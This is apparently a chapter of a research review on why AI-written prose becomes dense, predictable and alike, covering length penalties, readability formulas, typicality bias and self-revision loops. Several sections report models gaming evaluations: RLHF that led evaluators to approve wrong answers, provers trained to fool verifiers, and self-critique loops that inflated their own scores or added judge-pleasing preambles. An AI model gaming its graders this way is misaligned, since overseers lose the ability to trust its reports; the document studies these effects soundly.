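| Feature | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks the start of the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| Thing as the subject of a verb that normally needs a person or animal | "this asymmetry bites" | The literal meaning doesn't fit |
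| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It is unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long grammatical dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches…" | The reader must remember the subject until the verb arrives |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

As a human baseline, Clark and colleagues used 2,934 student essays that had received one of the top two marks, film and television subtitles for chat, and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding. All nine larger models used more rare word combinations than the students, and more often paired verbs such as "bite" with inanimate subjects. In chat, most of the nine also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" than the subtitles. The essays give the fairer comparison, because the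 students and the models had the same assignments. In chat, some of the stacked nouns may come from topics that film characters seldom discuss, such as money market funds.

To separate wording from subject matter, the researchers translated every sentence into Japanese and back. The resulting sentence has roughly the same meaning but usually a more ordinary form. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model must have used it in place of an available alternative. Almost all the larger models' text lost rare word pairs, and most of it also lost nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that".

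Machine translation makes most text more ordinary, which could produce the same pattern by itself. But text from the Llama models and from the base version of Olmo, which has only learned to predict text, changed much less. Within the Olmo family, the changes were larger for the version trained to follow instructions than for the base model, and larger still for the version trained to reason. This suggests that later training introduces the features.

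Developers can apparently reduce them too. Claude Opus 5.5 was lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings, and in eight of these the margins of error did not overlap. Habits of style vary by model version, so findings about any one model may soon be out of date.

Clark and colleagues measured linguistic features and inferred the difficulty from earlier research. They report no tests with readers, so their results don't show whether comprehension suffers, or by how much.

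Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, estimated reading times instead, also without having anyone read the AI text. They trained a model on people's eye movements and applied it to 496 news articles and GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of them. The predicted time per word was 233.4 milliseconds for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals. Because the rewrites were about 3% shorter, their predicted total time was slightly lower, at 115.6 seconds compared with 117.1.

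These differences are small compared with the model's typical error of about 15 milliseconds per word. Random errors largely cancel over 496 pairs, but a consistent error on AI prose would not, and the model was trained only on data from people reading human texts. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, yet each word was easier to predict from the preceding text. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), which tested six models from an older generation, including GPT-4o, instead found human text consistently more complex than the models' text.

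### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming is responsible for the dense style. A checker rewards a correct answer however awkward its wording, and a limit on length favours wording that packs more into fewer tokens. To test the second part of this idea, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. If the sentence was correct and properly formatted, the reward was

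1 − λ × number of tokens

and otherwise it was just the penalty. The coefficient λ sets the cost of each token. Many of the events had two correct wordings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", which is one token longer.

Under the formula for the ideally trained policy, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by exp(λ/β), where β is the KL coefficient. If the model originally leaves out "that" half the time and β is 0.04, training should raise the rate to 56% when λ is 0.01 and to 92% when λ is 0.1.

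In the experiment, the model's preference for short wording rose gradually with λ when there was a KL penalty. Without it, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People's choices depend on context, and they tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

The habit also spread to phrases that were not in the training data, such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread much less to unrelated constructions. Of the four that the researchers tested, only the genitive shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and this happened only without the KL penalty.

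The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It doesn't show that this happened to the frontier models, whose training the researchers could not observe. Leaving out "that" is also a mild change compared with stacking four nouns. Rewards based on human preference usually encourage padding instead. A developer who combines them with a length penalty may get text of a reasonable length that is still hard to follow.

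### Readability formulas

The cheapest automatic measure of clarity is a readability formula. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The story of the queen might include the sentence "Because the rebels controlled the harbour, the queen pardoned them in exchange for ships." It has 14 words and 20 syllables, which gives a grade of 6.7. It could be rewritten as "The queen let them off. They held the port. She got ships for it. They were the rebels." This version has four sentences, 18 words and 19 syllables, and its grade is −1.4, below the first-year school level.

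The rewrite is harder to follow. Readers don't learn who "they" are until the end, "for it" could refer to the port or the pardon, and it omits the reason for the pardon. If a developer gave one point of reward for each grade of improvement, training with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the rewrite relative to the original by more than 3,000.

In a similar but less extreme result from Guo and colleagues' study, three formulas rated GPT-4's summaries as easier than the human ones, although readers understood the human ones better. The formulas also did not reliably distinguish the human summaries from the technical abstracts they explained. For very short scientific summaries, however, *Not too long do read* (2025) found that seven formulas all rated the models' text as harder than both the human text and the original abstracts. A formula may detect dense writing, but a good score is weak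 evidence of clarity. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers who work on plain-language summaries still often rely on these formulas.

Guidroz and colleagues found that changes in the Flesch–Kincaid score correlated only weakly with people's judgements of how easy a text was to read, so they had one Gemini model rate readability from 1 to 10 and another look for information that the simplification had lost, added or distorted. A third model revised the instructions for simplifying over 824 rounds to raise the readability score minus the penalty for errors. The experiment with readers came afterwards, so it was an external check on the result.

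The penalty for errors is important because a text can become simpler by becoming less accurate. *FactPICO* (2024) found that in medical summaries by three older models, the simpler ones contained more invented facts. Tailoring a text to its reader can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues found that medical sources supported 64% of the explanations GPT-5.2 added when it wrote for no one in particular, but 51% when it had a profile of the reader.

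### Answers that persuade and answers that people can check

A reader who understands an argument should be more likely to find a mistake in it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how well people could judge the correctness of outputs from small models that are now old. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After RLHF, they approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness barely improved.

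The evaluators also caught fewer mistakes. With a reward model trained for the task, they approved 65% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 41%. They approved 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on simple tests that the programs passed.

Many people took the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received so little of the passage that it lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. In the programming task, a cap on output length may have encouraged dense code.

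When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it flat. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also changed several things at once, and the reward hacking disappeared with the newer model even when they shortened the passages again. The original evaluators were fooled, but the study is now better evidence about training in which neither the policy nor the reward can identify the truth than about RLHF in general.

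In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make correct answers easier to check. They worked on school mathematics, where training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow. They repeatedly trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept or wrong ones that would fool it. The verifier therefore had to learn to reject convincing but wrong solutions.

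People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though no people took part in the training. They also became worse at judging the deceptive ones, so the method produces a model that is good at deceiving people as well as one that explains clearly. The reward also depends on having an answer that can be checked, which most explanations of history or law lack.

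### How far comprehension tests could anchor the reward

Testing every output on people would cost far too much. The overall gain in Guidroz and colleagues' experiment was 3.9 points, and detecting a gain that small would take roughly 2,600 answers for each version of a text, assuming independent answers and the usual 95% confidence and 80% power. Detecting the 14.6-point gain on biomedical articles would take about 180 per version. Human tests are therefore more practical as an external check. A developer could train on a cheaper score and periodically test whether readers understand a sample of new outputs better than earlier ones.

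During training, a model could take the comprehension test in place of human readers. Guo and colleagues examined ten automatic measures, and only QAEval significantly predicted readers' comprehension. QAEval writes questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary. But a strong model would be a poor substitute for a person, because it can recall every word of a long passage and parse dense grammar. A smaller model, like Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, might get confused where people do, but someone would have to confirm this with real readers. The questions should also stay hidden from the policy, which could otherwise learn to state the expected answers and explain nothing else.

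The developer must also decide who the reader is. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared summaries at three levels of complexity. People who knew least about a topic found the simplest version much easier to read, while those who knew more saw little difference. One of Guidroz and colleagues' simplified passages explains that a macrophage is "a cell that eats up harmful things", which helps a patient but slows down a biologist. Asking people how much they know may not be a reliable way to identify the audience, since the workers in Guo and colleagues' study who called themselves experts did worst on the questions.

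Comprehension tests are most promising for explanations, where a developer can specify the facts to convey and the intended reader. They are less useful for fiction and poetry. A test could show whether a novel's readers know why the queen pardoned the rebels, but the writer may want them to wonder until the last page. Someone would first have to decide what readers should understand at each point, and that decision is partly a matter of taste.

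## Why the outputs grow alike

The rewards described so far score one output at a time, so a model isn't penalized for giving a thousand people nearly the same story. Variety can fall within one model, which then repeats itself, or across models, so that a user who switches models gets much the same answer. It can also fall in a culture, if published stories grow more alike because many authors use the same tools. Each of these can happen without the others. If one model always writes about lighthouses and another about clockmakers, each is repetitive but they don't resemble each other, and neither affects writers who ignore them.

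### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

Suppose the reference model answers a request with joke A 50% of the time, joke B 30% and joke C 20%, and the jokes are equally good. If the reward measures only quality, all three get the same reward, and the ideally trained policy keeps the 50/30/20 split whatever the value of β.

Typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar, probable wording, breaks the tie. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent it with an extra term in the reward:

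r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α × log π₀(y | x)

Here q is the true quality of the output, π₀ is its probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. When we put this reward into the formula for the ideally trained policy, the extra term becomes exp(α × log π₀ / β), which is π₀ raised to the power α/β. The policy is therefore proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x, y) / β)

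With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 4. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 87%, 11% and 2%. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 38% to 76%.

This change comes from a slight preference among the raters, who would choose A over C only 57% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the policy used to write A 2.5 times as often as C, and now writes it 39 times as often. Collecting more choices would not remove this bias, or any other that most raters share.

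Other preferences can narrow the output too, but typicality bias always favours whatever the reference model already wrote most.

### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They tested whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating in 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

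Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, and the estimate would count a preference for it as bias. In a separate check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the more predictable answers may also have been better. GPT-4 had also supplied the labels for one of the datasets.

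The estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output and the estimate uses the average per token. With the per-token average, the exponent for outputs of equal length is 1 + α / (β × number of tokens). If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, it is about 1.3 for a joke of 20 tokens and 1.03 for a story of 200. Three equally good stories of that length with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would keep almost exactly those probabilities.

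The bias could still change the prose considerably. If one story's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than another's, the same values multiply its odds by about 17. Typicality bias of the measured size could therefore make a model's writing more predictable. It would hardly make the model settle on one particular story, so if a model does that, something else must contribute.

### Asking for several answers at once

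Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. They ask the model for several answers and a probability for each. When they asked one model for a joke about coffee five times, it gave the same joke each time. When they asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gave five different ones. They argue this works because a narrowed model returns the most typical response to a request, and for a request for five jokes, that is a varied set.

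The experiment tested ten models, all now old, on continuing poems and stories and on writing jokes. The table compares three ways of prompting them. Measured variety runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how much the outputs differ in meaning, as calculated with a language model. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Output and measure | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
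|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, measured variety | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, measured variety | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, measured variety | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a list was enough to get between 59% and 89% of that gain. In the human ratings, the list accounted for almost all of the gain for jokes and almost none of it for stories. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports some loss of quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in smaller models.

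*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking models to give probabilities with their answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the answers when asked to list up to 50, and 84% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. The probabilities may matter more when a user wants answers in realistic proportions. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the name of a US state, the probabilities they got back matched each state's frequency in a large web corpus better than a plain list did.

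*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) helps explain why these requests work. In its experiment on random choice, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. But when it was asked to describe such a distribution in one response, its description was nearly exact, and a list of examples worked as well as stated probabilities. The model still had information about the alternatives, although it rarely produced them when asked for one answer at a time.

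### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of one repeated pattern. They gave five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models: a small reasoning model from the open OLMo 3 family, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

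Another language model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings. A statistical procedure then picked the 11 most dominant words from those that at least half the models used: the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and the setting lighthouse. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

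The 88.3% is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose words that were common in these same stories. Their comparison with human writing doesn't have this problem. Of 272,600 stories people posted on Reddit, 0.09% mentioned a lighthouse and 0.02% mentioned an Elias. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in 2,700 recent novels.

The 11 words were also rare in the text on which the models first learned to predict words, so that text doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno then searched the public data for OLMo 3's later training. It contained 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 (3.8%) used any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

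This shows that the model did not simply copy the proportions in its training data. The rising share is consistent with the later stages favouring the pattern, but doesn't establish that they did. When the data contained a preferred and a rejected story, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one, so it is unclear whether the 11 words made a story more likely to be preferred. They also didn't retrain the model without the 3,053 stories. They suggest that later training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and leave this for others to test.

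The 3.8% may also be the wrong figure to compare with the models' output. Many of the other stories were fan fiction, which people presumably requested by naming the characters. If most responses to the bare prompt "Write a story" had featured a lighthouse, the models' behaviour would be much less surprising. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures for them.

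Under the formula above, a template that few stories use can become the majority if it is the most common one. Suppose one template accounts for 3.8% of the reference model's stories, and 962 others account for 0.1% each. An exponent of 2 raises the first template's share to 60%, and an exponent of 4 raises it to more than 99%. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured is too small to produce such exponents for stories of several hundred words, so it can't be the whole explanation.

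### Banning a name

Character names are useful for studying repetition because they are easy to count. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. A model choosing at random from only 14 equally common names would repeat them about as often.

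Giving the model a list of forbidden names made those names rarer, but other names became common in their place, because a model that can't use Elara still has a most probable alternative. The share of names found in civil registries also fell by more than half.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a procedure that tracks how often names have been used. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes several sets of names with probabilities, and a program favours sets whose names have not appeared often. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%, with most of the improvement coming from the placeholders and the multiple proposals. The names stayed nearly as realistic as before, but stories with different names may still have similar characters and plots.

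### Where in training the variety goes

If typicality bias in human choices were the main cause of narrowing, most of the loss of variety should occur when a model trains on those choices. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with three types of Olmo 3 model trained from the same base model. Think reasons before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

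| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came while it was imitating examples from only two other models, before any preference training. Instruct learned from more varied sources and lost less at this stage, then lost more in preference training. So models in the same family can lose variety at different stages, apparently because of the data. The two versions are not fully independent, since Instruct's training started from the Think model after it had imitated those examples.

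These results don't rule out typicality bias, which could have shaped the two models that wrote the examples. In that case, the learner would inherit the narrowing by imitating them, and correcting the bias in its own preference data would come too late to prevent it. Jang and colleagues also found that OLMo-2 got worse at random choice at every stage of its training, and that Mistral, whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, had the same problem.

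Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories for each creative-writing prompt. The base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while the trained models' were about as varied as 2.6. Vocabulary became more varied during the same training, so counting distinct words would have suggested the opposite trend. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half their comparisons.

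Some of the lost variety may therefore have been bad outputs. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much of the drop in variety came from losing wrong answers and how much came from correct answers becoming more alike. The second effect accounted for only 38% of the drop on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Fiction has no such check, so it is hard to tell how many of the base model's 6.9 stories were worth reading.

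AI judges could make the narrowing worse if training led them to favor predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two older families of small models, through training as both writers and judges. By an outside model's estimate, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's, and Zephyr's were about 24% less surprising. In both families, nearly all of the drop came when the models were trained to imitate examples.

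When the same models judged which story was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, and growth of more than about five points is unlikely even for the most different pairs. The test used only ten prompts and models of seven billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the largest judges. The trained judges also became unreliable when asked which story was more "creative". One of them preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time.

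### Models that vary too much

Whether a model's outputs are too similar depends on how varied they ought to be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard. They divide the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and one below 1 means it varies too much. If people told the three jokes in the proportions 50/30/20, the policy that tells them 87/11/2 would have a ratio of about 2.

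Four small models answered questions from three large opinion surveys. Three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, where the comparison was based on program structure instead of exact matches, two Gemma models varied less than human programmers and two Qwen models varied more.

Training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer examples could push a ratio further from 1, and one model's ratio rose from near 1 to 2.2 before it recovered. The result fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that the breadth of the examples matters. It may not apply to fiction, where developers also want stories better than the average person's and so can't simply imitate a human sample.

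### Similar answers from different models

Sharpening can make separate models more alike even if they have no contact. Suppose a second model tells the three jokes in the proportions 45/35/20. It and the 50/30/20 model tell the same joke 37% of the time before training, and 65% of the time after training sharpens both with an exponent of 4. But if the second model favours joke B, with proportions 30/50/20, the same sharpening reduces their matches from 34% to 19%.

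Both patterns appear in Hamilton and Mimno's stories. All four models often wrote about lighthouses, but the name "Elias" appeared mainly in Gemini's stories, "Mara" in GPT's and "Elara" in OLMo's. "Mara" was more than 200 times as frequent in GPT's stories as in Claude's.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of similarity across models. It had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and compared the answers' meanings on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in advertisements for a phone case. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same company.

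A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues give figures for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally far apart, and describe them as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares answers that express different ideas to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar format. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question and format do not explain all of the similarity.

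The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the data Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2% of answers used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

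The models therefore agree on one metaphor even more than the description of two clusters suggests. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and neither study asked people for metaphors. The river is an old image for time, and many people might choose it too. Without a human comparison, the evidence shows that different models often give similar answers, but not that their answers are more alike than different people's would be.

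### People who write with AI

A model's repetitiveness affects a culture only through what people do with its output. Skobelev and colleagues summarize three experiments in which people worked with AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help can raise the ratings of individual stories but make them more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays varied less in content when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In the third experiment, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people who used another creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from person to person.

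All three experiments tested models that are now old. They also measured the writing of people given the same tool, whereas a culture includes people who use other tools or none. Still, they show why the problem may persist even if everyone notices it. Writers have a reason to accept help that improves their stories, and the greater similarity mostly harms people who read many stories.

The size of the effect depends on how much of what people read comes from models. Suppose models wrote a tenth of all stories from bare requests, and lighthouses appeared in those stories at the rate Hamilton and Mimno reported. Suppose people wrote the rest, with lighthouses at the Reddit rate. About 5% of all stories would then contain a lighthouse, nearly 60 times the human rate. The stories people wrote would be as varied as before, unless the writers began to imitate what they read.

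## What happens when a model revises its own work repeatedly

Developers often have a model criticize and revise a draft several times before a user sees it. This can correct mistakes, but in each round the model may also add more of its own habits to the text and overrate the result. For example, a model that often writes about lighthouses when it answers once may do so even more when it revises its own work.

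### Optimization without training

In a self-critique loop, one model usually acts as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge often gives each draft a score as well as criticism, and the author sees both when revising it. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the score is high enough.

The loop optimizes the text for the judge's score even though no weights change, because the model can see what lowered the score and revise accordingly. Some loops also discard any revision that scores lower than the previous version, which is similar to best-of-n sampling.

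Selection can raise the score even if the text never improves. Suppose ten revisions leave a story exactly as good as the first draft, and the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. If the loop keeps the version with the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.6 points too high.

### Twenty-three college essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's judgments of its own revisions with those of human readers. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old, revised each of 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications five times. The same model also judged the essays, using a rubric that covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It gave marks from 1 to 10 for each criterion and for the whole essay.

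Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities marked the essays using the same rubric, and three of them marked each version. No marker saw more than one version from the same series of revisions, so they could not reward an essay for having changed.

GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 scored its revisions much higher than people did. By the last round, its scores had levelled off, while the human scores had fallen. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human scores for them were rising by the end. For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, human scores stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few revisions.

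One of the essays is about a student whose choral speaking team failed to turn up for practice. It originally ended with the joke "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge asked for deeper reflection, so the author added two solemn sentences about trust and leadership after the joke, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7, so the marks evidently also contained a lot of noise.

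To look for the cause, Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the judge score each essay without access to earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could score these essays reasonably well, and something about the loop distorted the first copy's scores. They also varied whether the author and the judge were given one earlier round or three. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when both models were given the same number of rounds, and larger when both were given three. When one was given three rounds and the other was given one, the gap was not statistically significant.

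Their explanation is that an author and judge with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. Alternatively, a judge that can see its own advice may give credit for following it, but this doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one. With only 23 essays in each setting, some of the difference between settings may be due to chance.

### Ten rounds of translation

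Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how overrating grows. They ran six models, all now old, through repeated revision and calculated

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the true score)

The main test was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, scored from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. Most of the true scores came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation, but a graduate student also scored a sample of Yoruba translations from three models by hand. Measured against the student's scores, self-bias grew over ten rounds of revision from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations did not measurably improve.

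In one example, a Yoruba speaker reports having mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated this as four rats without diabetes having developed it, which reverses the meaning. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated". The human score was −11 before and after the revisions, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to 0.

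Selection probably explains part of the growth, because the loop accepted a revision only if the model's own score went up. When LLaMA 2 7B simply picked the best of its own translations, its self-bias was 8.8 points with one candidate and 20.9 with 32.

The revisions did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a similar result for literary translation with nine models. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, had less effect on accuracy of meaning, and brought the text closer to the revising model's style.

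### Models that prefer their own writing

Self-bias seems to be partly a preference for the model's own style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from another system, without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were less accurate, yet self-bias rose for all three models. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before paraphrasing them.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) tested this preference in a simulation where language models reviewed research papers over several rounds of revision. The reviewers had accepted every model-written paper after two rounds, but still rejected 5% of the human-written papers after five. The two groups may also have differed in quality. Average scores rose after revision by 0.30 points for the model-written papers and 0.36 for the human-written ones. Since only rejected papers were revised, some had probably scored low by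 chance the first time and would have gained without any changes.

Among current models, the weaker ones overrate themselves most. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models wrote data science projects, each with code and a short paper, and graded one another's work over three rounds. On average, a model graded its own final project about 9 percentage points higher than the other six did. The difference was +37 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and +23 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but −3 for GPT-6 Sol and −7 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two models that wrote the best projects.

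Much of this is general leniency. Gemini gave an average grade of 78% across all the projects it graded, while Opus gave 55%. That 23-point difference could account for most of the 30-point gap between their self-grading figures.

### Whether revision still goes wrong

In Alexander's experiment, feedback improved the projects. Graders other than the writer gave the final versions an average of 73%, compared with 65% when the writer had the same time and tools for revision but no feedback. Opus, the strongest writer, gained little from feedback, scoring 94% with it and 93% without. In the third round, about half the changes in score were smaller than the differences between a grader's repeated marks for the same project.

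All these graders were models, and they missed some of the same faults. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a good project, only the use of simulated data lowered the marks substantially. The experiment also didn't reproduce the conditions in which Pan and colleagues found the largest gap, because the graders did not see their earlier comments and the writers began each round in a new session. Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters and the strongest 2026 models, so it is unclear whether a long shared conversation would still distort the models' judgement.

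Other recent loops show similar problems. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) had one model write stories and another edit them. When the small model Gemma 2 2B played both roles, the average score it gave the stories rose from 74% to 91% over five rounds. The editor was told that each story was a revision and asked whether it was an improvement, which could by itself raise the scores.

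*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions to get better scores. The loop eventually made the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of the judge's favoured terms. The score went up, although the preamble added nothing.

A second look can also make a model's judgements less accurate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had models and people read 908 film reviews and guess the 1-to-10 rating given with each, then showed them an earlier answer and asked whether they agreed. Squared error rose by between 5% and 29% for the five main models, all now old, and fell by 18% for people. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the models barely changed and people improved by 6%. Newer models, including GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

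On the film reviews, people had more room to improve. Their average error started at 2.43, higher than every model's, and ended at 2.00, about the same as the models' error after revision. The question also invited disagreement. When told to revise only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less often and lost less accuracy.

The models' revised answers moved towards the ratings that the models tend to give by default. This shift mostly helped when models revised people's ratings, which were less accurate to begin with. Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer without outside information, but this can't fully explain the difference between models and people, because the people in the experiment had no outside information either.

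### Attractors

If each revision moves a text slightly towards a model's defaults, many revisions may bring it to those defaults. The defaults would then be an attractor, which is a state, or a small set of states, that a repeated process approaches from many starting points and then tends to stay in.

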